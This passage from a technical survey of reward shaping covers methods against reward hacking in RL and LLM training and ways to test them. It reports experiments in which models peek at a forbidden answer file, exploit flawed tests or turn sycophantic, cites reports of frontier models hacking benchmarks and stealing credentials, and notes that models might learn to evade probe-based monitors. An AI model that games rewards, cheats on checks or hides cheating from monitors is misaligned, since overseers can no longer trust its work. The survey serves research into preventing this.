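reward = r + λ × min(d, σ) if the answer is correct, and r otherwise.

Here σ is a fixed cap, and the weight λ shrinks during training. When the researchers gave the bonus for every answer instead of only correct ones, the model learned to earn it by writing longer and longer answers, and its test scores fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. With the bonus for correct answers only, neither problem appeared. On a hard question, a varied wrong answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, so the unconditional bonus had the same fault as rewarding a bicycle-riding agent for every metre towards the goal.

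The condition doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose one model is always correct and never earns a bonus, for an average reward of 1. Another is correct 90% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.2 whenever it is, for an average of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Training would favor the less accurate model, even though every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Skalse and colleagues' example of the coin-tossing cleaning robot shows the same problem. Lowering λ can remove this conflict. Once the bonus has shrunk to 0.1, the less accurate model averages 0.99, so training would favor the model that is always correct.

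On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.1 with both kinds of diversity bonus, compared with 40.7 for the same kind of training without a bonus and 41.8 for the best competing exploration method. On tests outside mathematics, the averages were 58.8, 55.2 and 56.0, in the same order. These gains are modest, but the advantage was larger when the model had several attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved 50% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, 6.7 percentage points more than the same competing method.

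### Limiting what a high score is worth

For open-ended conversation there is no answer check to confine the reward model, so the model can chase its score without limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit the benefit by comparing each answer with one from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

reward = σ(score of the new answer − score of the earlier model's answer).

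This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer. A lead of 0 gives 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Raising the lead from 4 to 10 adds less than 0.02 to the reward, so training does little to push the model toward extreme scores, which are the most likely to come from a fault in the reward model.

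Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. A larger language model then judged the trained model's answers against those of the earlier model. The table shows the trained model's win rate, adjusted for length.

| Reward in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of a running average | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
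| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the earlier model | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score produced answers that were more than twice as long as the earlier model's and almost always worse. Clipping did just as badly, even though it also limits the reward. A likely reason is that its limits move with the running average, so the model can keep raising both.

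Results varied more with other models. Training on the raw score eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, and the sigmoid kept both stable, but Qwen3-4B was stable either way. Gemma2-9B began to hack the reward after about 1,500 steps, while the smaller Gemma took about 10,000. This fits the finding of Pan and colleagues that more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more, but Fu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates for each model, so size may not be the cause. The sigmoid also made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. Fu and colleagues think it helps mainly by steadying the critic, a network in PPO that predicts the total reward, and GRPO has no critic. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the sigmoid-trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

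The sigmoid doesn't change which answer scores highest against a given comparison answer. It can favor a reliable answer with a lead of 2, which scores 0.88, over a trick that gives a lead of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.75. But a trick that gives a lead of 10 every time scores almost 1 and still wins.

A penalty for moving away from the earlier model adds some protection, and a formula shows how much. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

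(its probability under the earlier model) × e^(reward/β).

A reward between 0 and 1 can therefore shift the odds between two answers by a factor of up to e^(1/β). Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, which allows a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the bound hardly restricts how far training could eventually move the model and mostly slows the movement. Their results are consistent with this, because the best version of the model during training was only slightly better with the sigmoid than without it. However, the model stayed good for longer with the sigmoid, which gives developers more time to stop training.

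Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use the same formula to argue that a designer should sometimes exaggerate the differences in value between answers. In their example, the earlier model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on the true values raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, which gives the user an average value of 1.23. Training on 0 and 3 instead raises the share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. They prove that when the reward must lie between 0 and some limit, the best reward gives the full amount to answers above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average value that the resulting policy achieves.

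This is bilevel optimisation, as in the methods that let the task reward decide how much shaping to use. It supports the claim behind them that the best reward for training can differ from the true one. But in practice the user's true values are unknown, so a reward model stands in for them. An all-or-nothing reward would turn a small error by the reward model near the threshold into the largest possible one. Wang and colleagues tested the method only for steering a finished model while it writes, not for training one.

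### Penalising what hacked answers have in common

Instead of limiting the whole score, a designer can look for the part of it that pays for bad behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this after training has finished. They train a network to tell the trained model's answers from those of the model before RLHF, and treat the network's output as a reconstruction of the reward that caused the change. A second network breaks this reward into a sum of separate features, such as repeating the question or adding needless warnings. A feature counts as problematic if it adds more than usual to the reward of known hacked answers, by at least two standard deviations. The researchers then continue training on

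clean part of the reward − η × problematic part.

Suppose a long-winded answer gets 3 points from the clean features and 2 from padding, while a concise one gets 3.5 from the clean features and none from padding. The original reward favors the long-winded answer, 5 to 3.5. With η = 1, the long-winded answer's score drops to 1, so the concise answer ranks higher.

In a test where the researchers knew the true reward, the penalty raised it from 3.52 to 4.38. The best existing method they tried reached 3.95, and deleting the problematic features reached 4.21. In another test, ordinary RLHF had made a model refuse 23.4% of harmless requests. The penalty cut this to 8.2%, while the share of harmful requests the model refused rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

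The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, so somebody has to know what the hacking looks like. Osei's penalty for the cleaning robot had the same limitation. Beigi and colleagues' method goes further than a list of forbidden actions because the examples can reveal features nobody had named, but those features still come from the kinds of hacking in the examples.

### Rewards read from a model's internal activity

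Two teams published experiments in November 2026 that compute the penalty from the model's internal activity. While a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, and some patterns in these numbers indicate what the model is doing. A small detector called a probe can learn to recognise such a pattern from examples.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a number puzzle called Countdown. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it was given only a range containing that target. It could open a file containing the exact target, but the instructions forbade this. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn full reward without opening the file by finding this pattern. A solution after n attempts earned 0.8 + 0.2/n,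 whether or not the model had opened the file.

In each group of 32 attempts at a puzzle, the researchers scored every attempt by how strongly the forbidden pattern appeared in it, in standard deviations above or below the group's average. They then subtracted 0.4 times this score from the attempt's reward. An attempt that peeks and succeeds at once has a reward of 1, which a score of 1.5 lowers to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An honest attempt that succeeds on the fourth try has a reward of 0.85, which a score of −0.5 raises to 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05.

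Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that involved peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random pattern changed nothing. When the penalty used the real signal, peeking almost stopped and the honest success rate reached 96% to 98%, averaged over three runs. Removing the peeking attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

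The effect also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, although the models had not trained on these puzzles. The original model read the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% without reading it. After ordinary training on Countdown, it read the file in 99%. The models trained with the penalty read the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% without reading it.

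The researchers shrink the penalty when the rewards within a group are nearly equal. Once every attempt is honest, this keeps meaningless differences in the signal from driving training, a problem HERO can have when every attempt in a group is wrong. But if every attempt in a group peeked and succeeded, the rewards would also be equal and the penalty would be zero. The method therefore has to discourage peeking before it becomes universal.

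In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor before their model, GPT-OSS-20B, started to hack. They had another language model write examples of honest and dishonest solutions to programming problems, passed these through GPT-OSS-20B, and trained the monitor on the resulting internal activity. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B in an environment with flawed tests, where it could earn reward without solving the problem. Tokens the monitor flagged incurred a penalty, and an answer with many flags lost its reward for passing the tests.

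Hacking became frequent without the monitor but stayed near zero in all three runs with it, even after 720 steps, twice the original length of training. The monitored model also solved more problems without hacking than the unguided one. A simple linear probe did about as well, so the result supports shaping rewards from internal activity more than this particular monitor. A still simpler detector made the reward collapse, and the researchers stopped that run early. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that the monitor's signal remained more reliable when used as a reward than as a direct penalty in the training loss.

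In both experiments, the task reward itself encouraged cheating, just as the corridor's task reward encouraged driving over broken glass. A potential-based signal would have left that fault in place, whereas these penalties helped because they changed which behaviour was best.

Adjusting the reward of single examples doesn't work for every fault. Fel and colleagues also studied sycophancy, the habit of giving in when a user objects to a correct answer, in models that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Fewer than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic, yet the habit grew, apparently from the data as a whole. Adjusting single examples reduced the habit only about as much as slower training would have, and lost as much of the general improvement. Fel and colleagues succeeded by penalizing how much the model's preference between two answers depended on the sycophancy pattern.

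The signal is also a poor substitute for a task reward. When the researchers used an internal measure of harmfulness as the entire reward for Mistral-7B, its harmfulness score on one test fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of safe questions it answered fell from 98% to 80%. They had decided to accept no less than 80% when choosing which version of the model to keep. The reward did not include usefulness, and only a penalty for moving away from a reference model limited how far the model changed.

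### From experiments to developers' systems

Developers combine more reward signals than most of these experiments do, and DeepSeek-R1's mixture of rewards is one example. Mu and colleagues designed their rules for a chatbot that OpenAI fine-tunes repeatedly as its policies change. Yang and colleagues list Nemotron-3, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma 4 among recent open-weight releases and describe them as separate advances that lack a common framework.

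Hacking also happens outside experiments designed to provoke it. Fel and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that frontier models routinely hack the rewards of benchmarks. They also cite reports by OpenAI and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research of models stealing credentials. Apart from the work at OpenAI, the experiments in this section used models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters and one or two added signals. These experiments can show that a combination works in principle, but not how it behaves alongside a dozen other rewards in a much larger model.

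### Lessons that still lack a test

The lesson that transfers best from robots and grid worlds is that an unconditional bonus encourages reward hacking and tying the bonus to success makes it much safer. Penalties for known exploits also transfer. The evidence for potential-based shaping does not, even though this kind of shaping has the strongest theory. Potentials help robots by rewarding individual steps, while GRPO gives every token in an answer the same signal. A method that gave each token its own signal would be a fairer test. After any token, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(text so far), so the potential would act as an estimate of how well the answer is going. Gupta and colleagues proved in the BARFI paper that this shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, so any gain would have to come from less noisy updates. DIVER doesn't test the idea, because its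 bonus isn't potential-based in the required sense.

Learned weights are almost as untested on language models. Tao and colleagues chose HERO's ranges by hand, and found that 0.05 worked best when answers were easy to check, and 0.1 or 0.2 when only half of them were. On cart-pole, a program could learn such weights from the task reward. None of the experiments described here used this method to train a language model, where each trial would take far more computation.

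It is also unclear whether the method that repaired rewards on the tomato grid would repair a reward model. Its main strength was that judges compared the trained agent with a reference policy that behaved differently. Beigi and colleagues also compare a trained model with its earlier version, but they use the comparison to reconstruct the reward and rely on labelled examples to find the reward's faults.

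The robot findings may apply more closely when language models use tools. For a single answer to a prompt, limiting a model's action probabilities is equivalent to limiting the situations it reaches, as Laidlaw and colleagues noted. In a long series of tool calls, the two can differ, as they did for the robot on the ledge. Countdown and the chess puzzles involve tool calls, but only in short episodes with one obvious way to cheat. DIVER tests only single answers and leaves longer exchanges to future work.

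## What robustness to require and how to test it

People who disagree about reward shaping are often worried about different failures, such as a robot circling forever to collect a bonus or human judges being careless. Stating each worry as a requirement, with a test that a method could fail, lets designers compare the methods by the same standards.

Every such test needs a measure of success separate from the designed and learned parts of the reward. Bahrpeyma recommends the task reward itself when a method adds to it, and human judgement or another evaluator that training never uses when a method replaces it. The evaluator also shouldn't be used to decide when to stop training. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive aggressively in a racing game, kept the policies that did best on measures such as collisions, and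 then compared methods on those same measures. The comparison is fair because they treated every method alike, but a designer who can't see the measure while choosing a policy should expect lower scores.

### Loops that pay

No policy that repeats a loop forever should earn more reward than the best policy that completes the task. In a small task, a program can compute the best policy for the training reward and check that it reaches the goal. In a large task, the designer can script a few suspicious routines, such as standing still or stepping back and forth, and compare their total reward with that of a successful attempt. Scripted routines can reveal a bad reward, but they can't prove that a reward is good, because there may be a high-reward loop that nobody thought of.

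Potential-based shaping allows a more precise test. If the potential is zero wherever an episode stops, the discounted shaping rewards in each episode must add up to −Φ(s₀), and a program can check this sum. In the four-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, the sum should be 0. Suppose an agent visits cells 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2 and then runs out of time. If the programmer forgot to set the potential to zero at the cut-off, the sum is 0.9⁴ × 1, or about 0.66. The check also catches a γ missing from the shaping formula, which makes the sum 0.14 on the direct route.

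Only shaping that is required to leave the best policy unchanged comes with a proof that the agent can't gain by exploiting the added reward. For other methods, the evidence is experimental. BARFI learned a negative weight for a bonus that encouraged circling, and PBRR, a repair method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, stopped a robot from waiting at a sprinkler. For rewards written by language models, Bahrpeyma lists automatic checks for profitable loops as an open problem.

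### Useless, random and reversed hints

To test recovery, researchers can replace the designed reward with zero, random values or its own negative, and keep everything else the same. A method passes if, after the same amount of training and the same number of comparisons, the agent does as well as it would without any designed reward, within a margin fixed in advance. Researchers should report recovery time separately.

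Reversing the designed reward in every state is an easier test than reversing it only in some, because the error is consistent. Cao and colleagues trained an agent with a reversed designed reward and logged it separately from the learned correction. For the first 30,000 steps, the designed reward made up most of the total. By 50,000 steps, the corrected reward ranked almost every pair of clips correctly, and the correction soon outweighed the designed reward. Hu and colleagues used the stricter test, with the reward reversed only in some states, on cart-pole.

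The methods being compared also have to match in other respects. With the designed reward set to zero, Cao and colleagues' agent at first did worse than PEBBLE. They attribute this to PEBBLE's warm-up phase without rewards, which their method omits. Giving both methods the warm-up would isolate the effect of the missing designed reward.

Experiments are the only support for claims that an agent can recover from a badly designed reward, whether the method weights that reward by the task reward or corrects it from human judgements. The invariance theorem sets no limit on how long an agent takes to overcome a bad potential.

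### A floor under performance

A floor means that

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref),

where J is the expected score on the evaluator, π is the trained policy and π_ref is a reference policy that the designer names beforehand. The name matters because floors differ in height. HEPO compares the agent with a policy trained on the designed reward alone, EIPO with one trained on the task reward alone, and PBRR with a policy that people supply.

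To test for a floor, researchers can run the trained policy and the reference policy many times from the same starting situations. The trained policy passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate minus the reference policy's lies above zero, or above a small loss the designer will accept. Suppose the trained policy succeeds in 82 of 100 attempts and the reference policy in 80. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which policy is better. With 10,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 1 to 3 points, and the trained policy passes.

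That result covers one trained policy, and another training run might fail. Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, imposes a floor as a constraint, but they have no proof that training satisfies it, and HEPO beat training on the designed reward alone in only 62% of random pairs of runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a floor, but their assumptions include that judges never err. Their main graphs give the reference policy a score of 0 and the policy trained on the true reward a score of 1, so any negative score is a failure. These graphs cut off scores below −1, which makes them easier to read, but readers can't see how bad the worst failures are. They also publish the uncut graphs, which are the ones to check for safety.

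### Wrong labels

Researchers can reverse a growing share of the judges' answers and report the share at which performance drops below a level they chose beforehand. If that level is 80% success, Cao and colleagues' correction of a hand-written reward passes with 10% of answers reversed and fails with 15%.

Muslimani and colleagues offer a proof of tolerance for a different loss, Soft-TAC. Let y be 1 if the judge chose the first attempt and −1 if the judge chose the second. The loss for a pair is

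1 − y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted total rewards of the attempts and α is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to a difference. For a large α, the loss is close to 0 if the reward ranks the pair as the judge did and close to 2 if it doesn't. Suppose 30% of the answers about a pair are wrong. Ranking the pair correctly then costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, and ranking it wrongly costs 1.4, so the correct ranking still wins.

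They prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong labels don't change which reward is best under this loss if the error rate for every pair is below one half and some reward in the model's range fits all the correct labels. The error rate can differ from pair to pair. The proof covers careless errors but not a mistake that most judges share. For example, if 60% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong ranking has the lower loss.

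The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, so a few pairs that the reward can't fit may greatly worsen the fit to all the others. In the racing game, this kept the learned weight on progress along the track at 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0. Agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the ordinary loss. On three simpler tasks, the differences in the main measure of success were not statistically significant. The main experiments didn't vary the share of wrong labels, so the claim that Soft-TAC tolerates them rests mainly on the proof.

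### Longer training, new policies and new environments

A reward can look sound only because training stopped early. To check for this, researchers can freeze the finished reward and train a policy for several times as long, or with a larger network. The reward passes if the evaluator's score at the end is within a set margin of its earlier level, and fails if the training reward keeps rising while the evaluator's score falls.

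The frozen reward should also work for a policy trained from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2023 research in which rewards learned alongside one policy failed to train another. Their repaired rewards passed this test in three tasks, although the insulin reward failed the test of longer training.

Changing the environment is a harder test, and few experiments include it. Muslimani and colleagues collected driving data from 19 cars in the racing game, then trained agents to drive all 552. The learned rewards still produced the intended driving styles, but all the driving took place on one circuit, so the experiment did not test new tracks. Written rewards can fail badly when the environment changes, as many participants' rewards did when Booth and colleagues moved the food further from the water.

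Potential-based shaping provably preserves the task reward's optimal policies in every environment, but this ensures the intended behavior only where the task reward still measures the goal. Rewarding only the outcome may leave less to go wrong because it uses fewer hints, but it doesn't guarantee robustness either, because an agent can exploit a faulty check of the outcome.

### Warnings while training runs

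A warning signal is a number computed during training that changes before the evaluator's score falls. Researchers can test one by planting a known exploit in some runs, leaving others clean, and counting missed exploits and false alarms. They need both rates because a signal can catch most hacking and still raise mostly false alarms. For example, if a signal catches 90% of hacking, raises a false alarm in 10% of clean runs, and 5 of every 100 runs involve hacking, it raises about 14 alarms per 100 runs, of which only 4 or 5 are real.

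The most direct sign of reward hacking is a gap between the training reward and the evaluator's score, which Bahrpeyma recommends tracking throughout training. Logging the designed and learned parts of the reward separately shows which one is causing the gap. HEPO already estimates how much its policy outperforms the comparison policy, but this estimate can miss hacking that affects both policies, such as the loop in the corridor with a plain bonus.

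Proponents of the main views do not claim this property. The best evidence comes from language-model experiments in November 2026, in which penalties based on signals from a model's internal activity nearly eliminated cheating. But a model trained this way might learn to avoid triggering the signals while still cheating. A designer who puts one signal into the reward therefore needs a second, kept out of the reward, to detect whether the unwanted behaviour continues.

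### How the methods compare

In the table, "untested" means a method's main experiments did not measure the property. A pass applies only to the tasks the researchers tried.

| Property | Potential-based shaping | Learned weights (Hu and colleagues, BARFI) | Correction (Cao and colleagues) | PBRR (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | HEPO (Lee and colleagues) | Limit on visited states (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
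|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profit from loops | Proof | Passed on one grid | Failed on the tomato grid | Passed on the tomato grid | Untested; fails in the corridor by calculation | Passed on the tomato grid |
| Recovery from a bad hint | Passed with all labels wrong, one task | Reversed: passed; random: mixed | Passed, slowly in one task | Random network: failed; reversed: untested | Two rewards with a wrong sign, little help from the constraint | Outside its assumptions |
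| Floor against a reference policy | Proof for the best policy only | No floor set | No floor set | Proof under strong assumptions; passed in four tasks | Imposed without proof; ahead in 62% of pairs | Proof if the correlation is right; passed in four tasks |
| Wrong labels | Passed with a learned potential | Uses no labels | 10%: passed with written rewards; 15%: failed | Slight extra noise: passed; doubled: worse | Uses no labels | Untested |
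| Longer training | Proof for the best policy only | Untested | Untested | Two tasks passed, one failed | Untested | Untested |
| New policy or environment | Proof | New policy: passed; environment: untested | Untested | New policy: passed; environment: untested | Untested | Untested |
| Warning signal | Untested | Untested | Parts logged, untested as a warning | Untested | Gap tracked, untested as a warning | Untested |

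The proofs for potential-based shaping all hold relative to the task reward, even if that reward is wrong. The bottom three rows have the fewest entries, although they describe what happens after a designer puts a finished reward to use.

### Fair comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first ran each method three times. If PBRR and an alternative were equally good, the chance that all three PBRR runs would beat all three of the alternative's runs would be 1 in 20. They compared PBRR with five alternatives in four tasks, which makes 20 comparisons, so luck alone would produce about one such result on average. They later ran each method nine times, which lowers the chance that every PBRR run wins a given comparison by luck to about 1 in 49,000.

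From the nine runs, they dropped the two best and the two worst and averaged the other five. This keeps an outlier from deciding the comparison, but it also removes the rare severe failures that a robustness test is meant to find. The worst run should therefore be reported alongside the average.

Tuning can create a false advantage too. Suppose 20 settings of a method are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 runs will score about 19 points above the average by luck. Running the chosen setting again with new random seeds removes this advantage. Giving every method the same number of trial settings keeps the search fair.

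Baselines show which part of a method produces a gain. For a reward that changes during training, Bahrpeyma asks for comparisons with an agent without shaping, an agent with the best fixed potential, and the same method with its reward frozen. Without the frozen version, researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from the shaping reward itself or from its adaptation. A combined reward also needs runs with the designed part alone, the learned part alone, and their plain sum. Bahrpeyma also warns that benchmarks made sparse by deleting helpful rewards may keep a smooth structure that a learned potential can exploit, so success on them may not carry over to naturally sparse tasks. He proposes these rules as a standard but has not checked how many published studies follow them.

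### Judging a reward before training on it

All of these tests require training, which can take days. A cheaper check is to see whether the reward ranks recorded behaviour as people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, an earlier paper that Muslimani wrote with other colleagues, turns this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

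Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A reckless driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the reckless driver above the parked car. A person would reverse those two but agree with the rest of the ranking. The four cases form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five, so the rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A reward that put the parked car above the safe trip but got every other pair right would also score 0.67, although its best policy would be never to drive. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so the designer has to check which pairs are wrong.

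Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged in tasks that never end if the two behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. It can change the score for short clips, even when they start from the same state, because each clip's total reward still includes the potential of the state where it stops. The attempts also have to differ enough to expose the reward's faults. On a small grid, scores from 12 varied attempts correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

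In a study on that grid, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task score, so the coefficient measured agreement with the same standard the researchers used to judge the choices. Muslimani and colleagues later gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient, and in 20% with rewards from the five who didn't. The groups were small, and results varied widely within each.

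Other measures give the distance between two reward functions. The best known is EPIC, introduced by Gleave and colleagues in 2021. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* lists it as unaffected by potential-based shaping but dependent on a known true reward. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that give upper and lower limits on how much true reward a policy could lose in the worst case when the two rewards differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 1 means nearly opposite rankings, and almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A reward at a distance of 0.45 from the true one is therefore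 little better than a reward picked at random.

A designer who knew the true reward would train on it, so these distances are most useful in research, on test tasks where the true reward is known but hidden from the agent. They can also measure how far a repair has moved a reward from its first draft.

### Requirements that conflict

Cao and colleagues limit the correction for each step to between −1 and 1, so it can change the difference in reward between two actions by at most 2. Suppose a driving reward correctly puts braking at a crossing 3 points above accelerating, and wrongly puts tailgating 3 points above keeping a safe distance. Labels can't reverse either ranking on a single step with the limit at 1, but they can reverse either one if the limit is raised to 2. No single limit protects the first ranking while allowing labels to fix the second, because a limit restricts the size of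 a correction whether or not the correction is right.

Rescaling the designed reward has the same effect as moving the limit. Halving the reward reduces both differences to 1.5, which a correction limited to 1 can reverse. Cao and colleagues rescale only designed rewards whose standard deviation is above 1, and report that this changed nothing in their experiments. The experiments therefore don't show how the method handles a designed reward much larger than the correction.

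The squared penalty in the Bayesian derivation is more flexible than a fixed limit because enough comparisons can outweigh it. But a large batch of labels that share the same mistake can outweigh it too.

Soft-TAC has a similar conflict. It gives almost no weight to pairs that the reward ranks very differently from the judge, which limits the effect of wrong labels but also of correct labels when the reward is badly wrong. With α = 1 and the worse attempt scored 3 higher, the gradient towards the correct ranking is about 1% of what it is when the two attempts score equally. The Bradley–Terry gradient is still at 95% of its maximum. Soft-TAC might therefore be a poor choice for correcting a designed reward that ranks attempts in reverse.

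Tests should combine a poorly designed reward with bad labels, using the same settings. Cao and colleagues tested reversed rewards with correct labels, and wrong labels with sensible rewards, but did not report a test that combined the two problems.
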